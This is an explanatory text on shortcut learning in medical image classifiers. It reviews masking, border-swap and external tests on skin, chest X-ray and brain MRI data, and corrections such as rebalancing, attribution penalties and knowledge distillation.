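Black corners may also be related to the disease. Pewton and colleagues point out that a large lesion may not fit in the picture if the dermatologist zooms in far enough to exclude the corners. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions, so a network could be using the corners as an indirect measure of size. Such a network would still fail on images from an instrument that always leaves black corners.

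#### When a blacked-out border lights up

Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2020), in *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*, masked the borders of skin images before training as well as testing. Their largest data set had 7,818 images, of which 1,113 showed melanomas and the rest nevi. For each type of masking, they trained new VGG16 networks, computed Grad-CAM maps and used a program to sort the maps into those concentrated at the border and those concentrated at the centre. The last two columns group their counts by the network's prediction:

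| Images used for training and testing | Accuracy | AUC | Border maps among predicted nevi | Border maps among predicted melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 90.9% | 0.948 | 87% | 6% |
| Outer 30% blacked out | 88.2% | 0.937 | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| Everything outside a circle blacked out | 88.3% | 0.938 | 99% | 0% |
| Everything but the lesion and a thin margin blacked out | 87.0% | 0.930 | 52% | 14% |
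| Cropped to the lesion | 91.1% | 0.955 | 60% | 36% |

Nunnari and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy with a masked border as evidence that the border contains a bias. This evidence is fairly weak, because the mask could also hide parts of large lesions, or healthy skin useful for comparison. Cropping to the lesion also removed most of the border, yet accuracy did not fall. The cropped lesions filled more of the input, which may have made up for any cue the networks lost. Results on two smaller data sets, with 900 and 170 images, were too variable to settle the question.

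After the researchers blacked out the outer 30% of every image, 6,268 of the 6,270 attention maps for predicted nevi were concentrated at the border. The black pixels were the same in every image, so they could not have helped the network tell a nevus from a melanoma.

Nunnari and colleagues suggest that a network needs an "area of alternative attention" to justify a negative diagnosis. A simpler possibility is that the border adds a constant score for "nevus", which evidence of melanoma in the centre must outweigh. The border cells may also have picked up information from the lesion. The pattern also suggests that each map explained the class the network had predicted. If so, the two columns show maps of different outputs. A developer who saw only the maps could easily have mistaken the sharp difference between them for a border shortcut.

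### Exchanging borders between classes

The developer swaps the outer bands of a diseased scan and a healthy scan with the same dimensions, then runs both through the network. If the network relies on the border, the diseased scan's score should fall and the healthy scan's score should rise.

As with the Swap Test, the edit can leave a seam, and it moves any tissue in the band with the padding. Swapping bands between two patients with the same diagnosis is a good control because it creates similar seams without bringing in a border from the other class.

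The developer also has to choose pairs to suit the cue being tested. If both scans come from hospital A, the swap replaces one set of black bars with an identical set, so the scores will not change even if the network relies entirely on the bars. Pairs from different hospitals reveal that reliance. The developer can use pairs from the same hospital to find cues that differ between its sick and healthy patients.

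Pewton and colleagues describe an experiment by Nauta and colleagues that shows the effect of inserting a known cue. Nauta's group trained a skin cancer network on data in which only benign lesions had coloured patches beside them. When they inserted patches into images of malignant lesions, the number of wrong diagnoses rose significantly.

### Hiding the region of interest

If a network still predicts the diagnosis after the developer covers the lesion, it must be using something else in the image. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) covered lesions with black masks that removed progressively more clinical information. They trained and tested separate networks on each version of 2,594 ISIC images.

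The first mask followed the lesion's outline, so its shape remained visible. The second was a box around the lesion, which hid the details of the outline but not the approximate size. The third was a box of at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, enough to cover 70% of the picture if the lesion was in the centre. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment after replacing the background of every image with that of the average training image:

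| What remained visible | AUC with original background | AUC with average background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Black silhouette of the lesion | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black box around the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Black box covering about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The AUC of 0.711 in the bottom row attracted attention because 157 German dermatologists had reached 0.67 on a benchmark of skin images with the lesions visible. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark used a different set of 100 images and included only melanomas and nevi, while Bissoto's data also included a third type of lesion.

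In the second column, a black silhouette on an uninformative background gave an AUC of 0.727, not far below the 0.773 with real skin around it. Most of the performance in that row could therefore have come from the lesion's shape and size, which dermatologists also use. Even the largest box left some information about the lesion, because it was centred on the lesion and grew when a lesion was too big for it. The drop from 0.711 to 0.598 is therefore better evidence than the 0.711 alone that the skin and border contained a cue.

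*Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues, 2020) uses masks that preserve the lesion's shape because shape is important for diagnosis. Such masks are suitable for testing how much the lesion's colour and texture contribute. To test dependence on the border, a mask of the same size and position in every image is safer, provided it is large enough to hide every lesion.

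The cue in the skin images is still unidentified. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven visible artefacts by hand, including dark corners, rulers and ink marks, and found only modest correlations with malignancy. The networks may have combined several weak cues, but the researchers think it more likely that the networks detected subtle differences in equipment or procedure.

Even a small change in a mask can affect the result. Maron and colleagues also trained networks on ISIC images in which software had blacked out everything outside the lesion. On the Portuguese images, these networks correctly classified 82.4% of nevi when the same software made the masks, but only 63.2% when a dermatologist drew them. If a developer masks images only at test time, some of the change in score is therefore likely to come from the mask itself.

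### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, combined both kinds of test. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with software-generated outlines of the lungs. The five labels were an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion). They prepared five versions of each image:

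- the full image
- the image without the lungs, removed along their outline
- the image without a rectangular box around the lungs
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangular box around the lungs.

They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version, using five splits of the training data, then tested every network on all five versions. When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93. Networks trained and tested without the lung box still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition, and pneumonia had the lowest.

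A network can estimate a patient's age and sex from the shoulders, neck and abdomen, so an AUC of 0.5 is too low a baseline. Sourget and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers on only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. These classifiers had AUCs of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.70 for pneumothorax, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for cardiomegaly. The networks given images without the lung box did better on all five conditions, so they must have found other information in the rest of the image.

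Some of that information may have been real evidence of disease. The heart remains visible when the mask follows the lungs' outline, and fluid collects in the space around the lungs, which the mask may not cover completely. The box hides more of this evidence, but its dimensions remain visible. Sourget and colleagues split the images 80/20 but don't mention keeping each patient's images together, so patient overlap between the two sets could also have raised the AUCs.

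Networks trained on full images and tested without retraining did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, for every condition. With the lungs cut out precisely, the AUC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was close to 0.5 or below it.

Unfamiliar inputs could explain much of this result, so it is not necessarily strong evidence that the networks ignored the lungs. A pair of lungs on an empty background looks less like a normal X-ray than an X-ray with the lungs missing does. The network's internal features were consistent with this. Their average cosine similarity to those of the full image was 0.90 without the lungs and 0.76 with only the lungs, where 1 means the same direction.

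Sourget and colleagues then gradually enlarged the masks. For images without lungs, the AUC for most conditions fell most steeply only after the mask covered most of the picture. For pneumonia, it stayed above 0.5 until nothing was left. For images with only the lungs, performance approached that on full images only when a wide margin of surrounding tissue was included. The networks were therefore using areas near the lungs and sometimes close to the image border. SHAP maps of images without lungs also highlighted the edges, but the researchers could see nothing there to explain this.

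A radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 X-rays to test whether ordinary signs of disease remained visible. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found 2. Both were in images masked along the lungs' outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which that mask leaves visible. Obvious signs outside the lungs are therefore unlikely to explain the networks' performance. However, the test was small and had only one reader, who did not know the direction of the X-ray beam. A network might also detect faint signs of disease that a person would miss.

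When the same procedure hid the optic disc in retinal photographs, glaucoma detection was near chance, so hiding the region of interest does not automatically produce a high AUC.

### Training a network on the border alone

Even if a network trained only on the border does well, the original network may not use the same information, and the information may be legitimate.

Karahan and Şanlıöz (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive*, show both limits with radar images of six kinds of small flying target. They trained classifiers on features from a ResNet18 that was given only a thin ring at the edge of each image. With rings 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, the classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average over the six classes) was 75%, 79% and 82%, compared with 17% for guessing.

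Yet training without the outer 2, 4 or 8 pixels gave 87%, 89% and 91%, compared with 89% for the whole image. The edge alone was enough for good performance, but it wasn't necessary. The rings also contained the outer part of the real radar signal, so the researchers did not count the result as proof of a shortcut. In a chest X-ray, a border ring could similarly contain the lower edge of the lungs, where fluid collects.

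A narrower band that contains only padding reduces this problem. The developer should also test a version with everything removed from the image, and the classifier must do no better than guessing on it. If it does better, information about the label is reaching the classifier some other way. In the radar study, one supposedly empty version still gave 33% because a few coloured pixels remained in images of one class.

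### Running an external test

An external test can reveal that a network performs badly elsewhere, but the fall may have several causes. Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on 22,004 images from the NIH:

| Condition | AUC, trained on full images | AUC, trained without the lung box | AUC, trained on the lung box only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
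| Effusion | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The networks trained without the lung box did little better than guessing on the NIH images, as expected if they had learned cues specific to PadChest. But the NIH images were all full X-rays, so both the hospital and the presence of lungs differed from training. Testing these networks on NIH images without the lung box would have separated the two effects. The networks trained on full images did not have this problem, so their low AUCs are better evidence of poor transfer.

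Good external performance doesn't rule out a shortcut. When Bissoto and colleagues covered about 70% of each skin image with a box, the AUC was 0.711 on new ISIC images and 0.715 on images from a separate teaching collection. Whatever the networks had learned from the remaining skin and the box's position and size was equally useful in both collections.

When no outside images are available, developers can hold back the images from one scanner, ward or other group in their own collection. When Seo and colleagues held back some of the hens' cages, their best network had an F1 score of 94.8% on new images from cages it had trained on, but only 60.5% on unseen cages. The camera model also changed for one of the three pairs of cages they held back. A fall like this shows that the original score was too optimistic, but only an intervention can test whether the padding, the background or the camera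 caused it.

### Combining the tests on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated the consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using external tests, attention maps, generated images and edited X-rays.

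One collection combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The second, from the Valencia region of Spain, combined 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from several hospitals with 96,270 older X-rays from one hospital. DenseNet-121 networks trained on the first collection did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish collection also did poorly on the first, so drawing all the training images from one region had not made the networks reliable on images from elsewhere.

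DeGrave and colleagues then looked for other explanations, but simpler networks had the same difficulty. The X-rays from publications might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The attention maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. In the map for one COVID-19 X-ray, the bottom corners were brightest. The maps used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many real X-rays as baselines, so a black border could still be highlighted.

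To see what distinguished the two groups of images, the researchers trained a generative network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. It changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but also altered the side markers and the brightness of the image borders. These changes show how the groups differ, but not which differences the diagnostic networks use. The diagnostic networks reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, but because the lungs and borders had changed together, this could not show which change affected the classification.

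Editing one feature at a time gave more specific evidence. The researchers exchanged the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the effect with that of 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated the p-value as follows:

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of random patches and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. In the positive X-ray, the exchange lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. None of the random patches lowered them more, so p was 1/1,001, or about 0.001. In the negative X-ray, the exchange raised the log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. For that image p was 0.005, which means four random patches had a larger effect. The network was so sensitive to some arbitrary edits that the size of the change would have been hard to interpret without the random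 patches for comparison.

Another edit tested the position of the body in the frame. The shoulders tended to appear at the upper border in the COVID-19 X-rays and slightly lower in the others. Moving the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray into the top corners raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 6.57, again more than all but four of 1,000 random patches. The cue here was the anatomy at the border, so changing the colour of any padding would not have exposed it.

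The difference in shoulder position also existed in the Spanish collection, so a network could use it in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either could become a shortcut if it was linked to COVID-19 in both collections. They concluded that shortcuts probably produced some of the performance that remained in the external test, and that signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the total performance, though they did not measure that share directly.

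## Correcting the data or the training and checking the result

Once an intervention test has shown that a diagnosis depends on the border, the choice of correction depends on how the border came to predict the disease. Changing the colour of black bars won't help if the network is reading a metal token next to them. Balancing hospitals against each other won't help if the cue separates sick from healthy patients within one hospital. A correction can also leave part of the cue in place or add a new one:

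| Cause | Correction | What can remain or appear |
|---|---|---|
| Black bars differ between sources | Crop every scan to one shape, then use the same padding or random padding for all | Differences in sharpness from resizing |
| Padding repeats the pixels at the edge of the scan | Fill with one fixed colour or a random one | A straight line between fill and tissue |
| Framing differs between classes, and feature-map padding marks position | Random crops; reflected feature-map padding | Crops that lose the lesion but keep its label |
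| Text, tokens or dark corners surround the organ | Crop to the organ | Crop dimensions that reveal the organ's size |
| Background tissue predicts the diagnosis | Mask the background | The outline of the mask |
| Sources have different disease rates | Rebalance the sources | A few patients repeated many times |
| The network still uses the background | Penalise attribution outside the region of interest | Cues inside the organ |

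### Padding and framing

With random padding, the software chooses a new margin width, position and fill colour each time it uses a training scan, following the same rule for every patient. The padding bars remain visible but should no longer predict the disease.

Random widths are not enough if the scans have different shapes. In the earlier two-hospital example, hospital A's scans were three quarters as wide as they were tall, and hospital B's were square. Suppose the software shrinks a scan from hospital A to a height of h pixels and places it on a 224-pixel square. The padding at the sides totals 224 − 0.75h columns and the padding above and below totals 224 − h rows, a difference of h/4. For hospital B's scans the difference is always zero, so a network could still tell the hospitals apart by comparing the two totals.

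Cropping every scan to the same proportions before padding solves this problem but removes a quarter of the width of hospital B's scans. Resizing could still leave differences in sharpness like those that separated the mammograms by label.

Random crops weaken the link between position and label, and they helped in the segmentation experiment on skin lesions. They are riskier in diagnosis, where one label covers the whole image. If a crop misses the lesion but keeps the image's label, the network learns to classify healthy tissue as diseased. Trimming only a little limits this risk. Keeping 90% of the width and height still moves the frame but removes only 19% of the area.

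Padding the feature maps with reflected values instead of zeros also makes it harder for the network to infer position, but it doesn't remove black bars from the input. The developer has to retrain the network after this change because its filters have adapted to zero padding.

Some routine training steps create borders. Rotating a scan by ten degrees leaves black triangles in the corners. If the developer rotates only the rarer class to produce more examples of it, the triangles become a shortcut. In *Crop it, but not too much*, a 2021 follow-up to their masking study, Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag avoided black bands by resizing images to a square and then rotating them only in steps of 90 degrees.

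### Rebalancing the sources

Rebalancing leaves the bars in the images but makes them useless for predicting the disease. One way is to give each patient a weight in training:

weight(s,d) = N(s) · N(d) / ( N · N(s,d) )

Here N is the number of patients, N(s) the number from source s, N(d) the number with diagnosis d, and N(s,d) the number with both. In the two-hospital example, the weights are as follows:

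| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, diseased | 800 | 0.56 | 450 |
| Hospital A, healthy | 200 | 2.75 | 550 |
| Hospital B, diseased | 100 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Hospital B, healthy | 900 | 0.61 | 550 |

The rule "bars mean disease" is now right for 450 diseased and 550 healthy patients out of 2,000, so its accuracy falls from 85% to 50%. But hospital B's 100 diseased patients count as 450, which makes them easier for the network to memorise. A developer who copies scans instead of weighting them must divide the patients into training and test sets first, or copies of one scan may end up in both.

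Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with feature disentanglement, which tries to keep information about the disease and the cue in separate parts of the network. Their network reduced each image to four numbers. It predicted the disease from one pair, z₁, and the cue from the other pair, z₂. Training minimised

loss = classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the pairs depend on each other and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version of D was distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are independent. Another was an estimate of their mutual information, the amount that one pair reveals about the other.

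They tied fluid around the lungs to patients' sex in chest X-rays, and drusen (deposits under the retina) to an artificial image filter in retinal scans. In training, 95% of the images followed the link. In the hardest test, 95% went against it:

| Method | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, retinal scans | Accuracy of reading sex from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
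| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing provided almost all of the improvement. The remaining difference of 0.01 is smaller than the variation between training runs. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation helped more and made the results more consistent. Distance correlation alone did little for the X-rays, perhaps because disease and sex were statistically dependent in the training data. Features that described both accurately would also have been dependent, so the penalty would have worked against accuracy until rebalancing removed the dependence.

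The last column of the table is for the chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. After rebalancing alone, the disease features still contained information about sex, although the AUC was nearly the same as with the other successful methods. That information could matter again if someone trained the network further on unbalanced data.

Rebalancing is a sensible first step when the cue has a label. Black bars are easy to label because software can measure them, and the source of a scan is usually in the hospital's records. On the X-rays, training with rebalancing took 2 minutes, compared with 3 minutes with distance correlation added and 52 minutes with mutual information.

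### Cropping compared with masking

Nunnari and colleagues tested cropping and masking on the three skin-lesion collections from their 2020 study. This time they trained ten networks for each version of the images, each tested on a different tenth of the data. The results for the largest collection were:

| Images used for training and testing | Accuracy | Melanomas detected | Moles correctly classified |
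|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 90.2% | 75.2% | 92.6% |
| Outer 30% blacked out | 89.8% | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Everything but the lesion blacked out | 88.5% | 76.2% | 90.5% |
| Cropped to the lesion | 92.6% | 80.1% | 94.7% |
| Cropped to the lesion, remaining skin blacked out | 83.3% | 75.7% | 84.5% |

In 2020, blacking out the outer 30% of each image lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, which the researchers treated as evidence of a bias in the border. When the experiment was repeated, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant and makes that interpretation doubtful.

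Cropping raised accuracy, probably because the enlarged lesion kept more detail. Blacking out the skin that remained in the crop lowered accuracy by more than nine points. In the two smaller collections, cropping made no significant difference, but doing both significantly lowered accuracy in one of them.

Nunnari and colleagues also measured how much Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the lesion and its surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1. For moles in cropped images, the average overlap was 0.20 with the lesion and 0.40 with the skin around it. When they blacked out that skin, the overlap with the lesion rose to 0.34 and the overlap with the surrounding area fell to 0.16. A dermatologist would want this shift towards the lesion, but the networks had become worse at recognising moles.

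The researchers repeat their 2020 suggestion that a network needs an area outside the lesion to attend to when it classifies the lesion as not melanoma. Healthy skin could also serve as a colour reference, and errors in the software's outlines could have cut away part of the lesion. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but all three are reasons to leave some surrounding tissue in the crop.

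### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's disease

The Costa Rican researchers proposed masking out everything except the brain, which is already a common step in Alzheimer's research. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues studied what networks learn from such scans.

The researchers selected 990 ADNI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, matching the groups by age and sex. All the scans came from one phase of ADNI and from 3-tesla scanners, so a network could not infer the diagnosis from field strength. The researchers kept each person's scans in the same set and warped every brain to fit a common template.

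They prepared each scan in eight versions, four with the skull and four without. In each group, one version kept its grey values and the other three were black and white, with thresholds at 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. The lowest threshold keeps most of the tissue, so the image is little more than a silhouette. The middle one also shows the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers that widen as the brain shrinks, and the highest adds some of the shape of the hippocampus.

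For each version, they trained the same small 3D network up to 30 times, using ten divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. They also tested the trained networks on 759 scans from two Austrian studies, one of healthy people and one of patients with dementia. The mean accuracies were:

| Version of the scan | ADNI, with skull | ADNI, stripped | Austria, with skull | Austria, stripped |
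|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | About 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | About 68% |

On ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised accuracy by more than ten points. Removing all the grey values from the stripped scans did not reduce accuracy at the highest threshold and reduced it by two to four points at the others. The texture of the brain tissue therefore added little to what its shape already provided.

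Tinauer and colleagues compared pairs of networks with McNemar's test, which uses only the scans that exactly one of the two networks classified correctly. The test calculates how often coin tosses would split those scans between the two networks at least as unevenly as observed. The researchers compared the network for stripped grey scans with each of the other seven, run by run, for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. After they corrected for the number of tests, about 120 of the 600 comparisons remained significant. Only 13 of those involved the stripped black-and-white scans, and another 7 involved the unstripped scans with the highest threshold.

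These tests are weak evidence that the networks performed equally well. Each test set had only about 300 scans, and every accuracy difference that reached significance was about ten points or more. The tests could easily have missed a real loss of three or four points. Still, accuracy of about 78% from a near-silhouette is strong evidence that shape alone is informative.

LRP maps of the skull-stripped scans showed relevance mainly at the tissue boundary. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping created a Clever Hans effect by giving the network an artificial contour to use.

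The main objection is that the outline of the brain also reflects real atrophy. Doctors already use brain volume as a marker, and the researchers themselves call it a well-established feature. Warping the scans to a template removes only some of the effect of atrophy, so a network that measures volume may be using a crude sign of disease rather than a shortcut in the usual sense. The result on the unstripped scans with the highest threshold supports this objection, because a network reached 78.0% on them without any artificial brain outline.

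The Austrian results at least partly support the researchers' interpretation. The ten-point advantage of skull-stripping shrank to 0.6 points, because the network for stripped scans lost almost nine points while the one for unstripped scans lost none. Tinauer and colleagues also found that stripping shifted the number of remaining voxels in the Austrian scans relative to ADNI, by different amounts for patients and healthy people. Without stripping, the volumes were similar. The mask therefore added a difference that did not come from the disease alone.

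But skull-stripping can't explain the whole pattern. Two of the black-and-white versions also fell to about chance in Austria with the skull left in, so the thresholds themselves transferred badly. The researchers had also tuned the network's design on stripped scans, which may have increased the original advantage.

The network most plausibly used real atrophy as outlined by a particular masking program. A developer could test this by stripping the same scans with a second program, or by enlarging every mask by two voxels. Neither step affects the patient's atrophy, so a large change in the scores would mean the network depends on the mask.

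### Penalising attribution outside the organ

Developers can also leave the image alone and change what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = − Σₙ Σₖ y(n,k) · log p(n,k)
  + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [ A(n,j) · ∂/∂x(n,j) Σₖ log p(n,k) ]²
  + λ₂ Σᵢ θ(i)²

The first line is ordinary cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For image n, y(n,k) is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and p(n,k) is the probability the network gives to class k.

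The second line penalises the network for relying on irrelevant pixels. A(n,j) is 1 if someone has marked pixel j of image n as irrelevant, for example in a black bar, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would change if that pixel, x(n,j), changed slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally. An image without marks adds nothing to this line, so the developer doesn't have to annotate every scan.

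The third line is a standard penalty on large weights θ(i), which discourages overfitting. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ control the strength of the two penalties. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two lines are similar in size, and they set it to 1,000 in most of their experiments.

Some training methods penalise a network's sensitivity to irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones, because a confident network may have small gradients everywhere. Gradients in a black bar should be close to zero, but nobody knows in advance how large those inside the lungs should be.

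The formula has a weak spot in a network with two classes. If p is the probability of disease and s the log odds, the derivative in the second line simplifies to

(1 − 2p) · ∂s/∂x(n,j)

The penalty is zero at p = 0.5, however strongly the border affects the log odds, so it acts mainly on confident predictions. Like gradient-based maps, it also misses features whose effect has levelled off, so a network could keep using a bar without being penalized.

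Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a small fully connected network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% in the test when there were no patches. The gradient maps highlighted the patch, and penalising the gradients there overcame the problem.

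This correction can work with few annotated images. In another experiment, a network could classify tiny coloured images using either the corners or the top row, and it always relied on the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 5% of the images made it switch to the top row. As few as 50 marked images, 0.2% of the data, were enough if the researchers included some in every training batch.

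#### Medical results

Zhang, Hann and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection*, applied a related penalty to heart scans. The task was quality control: for each of six segments of the heart muscle, the network had to decide whether the patient's movement had spoiled the image. Grad-CAM maps showed that it sometimes responded to the stomach, the lungs or the wrong segment. The researchers therefore added a loss that compared each segment's Grad-CAM map with an outline of that segment:

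loss = Σₛ cross-entropy(map of segment s, outline of segment s) + classification loss

They needed the outlines only for training. On 2,568 images, agreement with a human operator about whether any segment showed motion rose from 89.8% to 91.5%. The operator had found motion in only 321 images, so a network that labelled every image motion-free would have reached 87.5% agreement. The AUC, which is more informative, rose from 0.874 to 0.891. The gain was larger in 163 images with other kinds of artefact, where average agreement over the segments rose from 83.2% to 90.6%. Better focus should help most in these images because they contain more distractions.

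The operator was also an imperfect standard. Zhang and colleagues asked a second person to rescore the images on which the network and the operator disagreed, and that person agreed with the network more often than with the operator. All the patients had the same heart condition and there was no external test, so the gain may not carry over to other patients or to diagnosis.

Gwak, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-guided jaw bone lesion diagnosis in panoramic radiography using minimal labeling effort*, combined cropping with a penalty in a diagnostic task. They cropped dental X-rays from 1,280 × 720 to 940 × 520 pixels, which removed text naming the hospital and the machine. They then turned each Grad-CAM map into a nearly black-and-white mask and penalised poor overlap with a radiologist's outline of the lesion:

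attention loss = 1 − (area shared by map and outline) / (area covered by either)

Gwak and colleagues raised accuracy from 92.41% to 96.57% by adding outlines for only 5% of the lesions in the training set. Their dataset had 716 X-rays from one hospital, with a fifth set aside for testing, so the gain corresponds to fewer than ten test images. They applied the crop in every version, so the gain from the outlines doesn't show how much the text mattered.

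#### Better maps without better generalisation

Ross and colleagues reasoned that if maps describe a network's behaviour faithfully, correcting the maps should correct the behaviour. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tried to confirm this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* but found evidence against it.

They compared the penalty of Ross and colleagues with three other methods. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, which avoids the weak spot at p = 0.5. Activation difference, their own method, runs each image through the network twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the region of interest shuffled, and penalises the distance between the internal features:

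loss = classification loss + λ · ‖features(shuffled image) − features(intact image)‖

The last method trains a second network to tell the two sets of features apart, and trains the main network to make it fail. Shuffling destroys shapes in the background without leaving the sharp outline of a black mask. But it keeps the same pixel values, so the total amount of black padding could still act as a cue.

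In a synthetic test, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. A marker in a bottom corner indicated the correct class in the training images and the wrong class in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the marker and had a test AUC of 0. All four methods shifted the maps away from the marker and improved the test results, although the two gradient penalties made training unstable and never reached the best performance. Across these networks, better maps were associated with higher AUCs.

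In a control experiment, Viviano and colleagues trained a network only on images with a shuffled background and tested it on intact ones. The network generalised well, but its maps still highlighted the marker.

They then built two tasks from real medical images, one linking the disease to the hospital and the other linking it to the view direction, and changed the link in the test data. The methods helped the networks generalise, but how well a map matched an expert's outline was not strongly related to how well the network performed.

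Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to one part of the image. A scanner's grain or contrast affects the lungs as well as the margins, so penalising a network for using areas outside the lungs doesn't stop it from using the same grain or contrast inside them. Their integrated gradients and occlusion measurements could not detect a black padding bar, because both used zero as the replacement value. This limitation doesn't justify assuming that a network is sound because its map highlights the right region.

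The cardiac result is compatible with theirs. Zhang and colleagues wanted to judge one segment of the heart at a time, and the distractions were elsewhere, so location was a large part of the problem. A penalty on location suits a hospital cue that covers the whole scan less well.

### Learning from a small clean data set

Rebalancing requires a label for the cue, and a location penalty requires outlines. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, avoid both by training a "teacher" network on a small set of images that someone has checked for shortcuts. A "student" network then learns from the larger, biased collection while also matching the teacher's predictions:

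loss = cross-entropy + Σᵢ KL(student at layer i, teacher at layer i)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The researchers attached a small classifier to each of several layers to get predictions from inside a network. The student's predictions therefore have to match the teacher's throughout the calculation, not only at the end.

They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and planted shortcuts in the student's images. The teacher used 20% of the training data, without shortcuts. In the student's images, the shortcut predicted the disease perfectly. The AUCs on X-rays from another hospital were:

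| Planted shortcut | Ordinary training | CutMix | Student with teacher | Training on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a fixed place | 0.548 | 0.692 | 0.759 | 0.737 |
| Square in a random place | 0.688 | 0.724 | 0.763 | 0.737 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.461 | 0.526 | 0.733 | 0.737 |

CutMix, which requires fewer resources, replaces part of each training image with a piece of another. It helped against the fixed square, which resembles a border marker, but did little against noise. The teacher helped in all three cases. On test images in which the fixed square no longer predicted the disease, the student did better with guidance at five inner layers (AUC 0.747) than with guidance only at the final output (AUC 0.640).

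The method's main weakness is that the teacher needs clean data. When Boland and colleagues left the fixed square or the noise in just 5% of the teacher's diseased images, the student's performance began to suffer. Someone therefore has to find the obvious cues in the small set, even if not in the large one. The main comparisons also omit the teacher's own score, so they don't show how much the student gained from the biased images. We don't yet know whether the method works as well on shortcuts that nobody planted.

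### Rechecking the corrected network

The developer should repeat the original checks with the same settings. The maps should use the same layer, raw scale and border definition, and the intervention tests should use the same edits and controls. If the correction changed the image's shape or removed its margins, the developer also has to measure a band that covers the same tissue as before.

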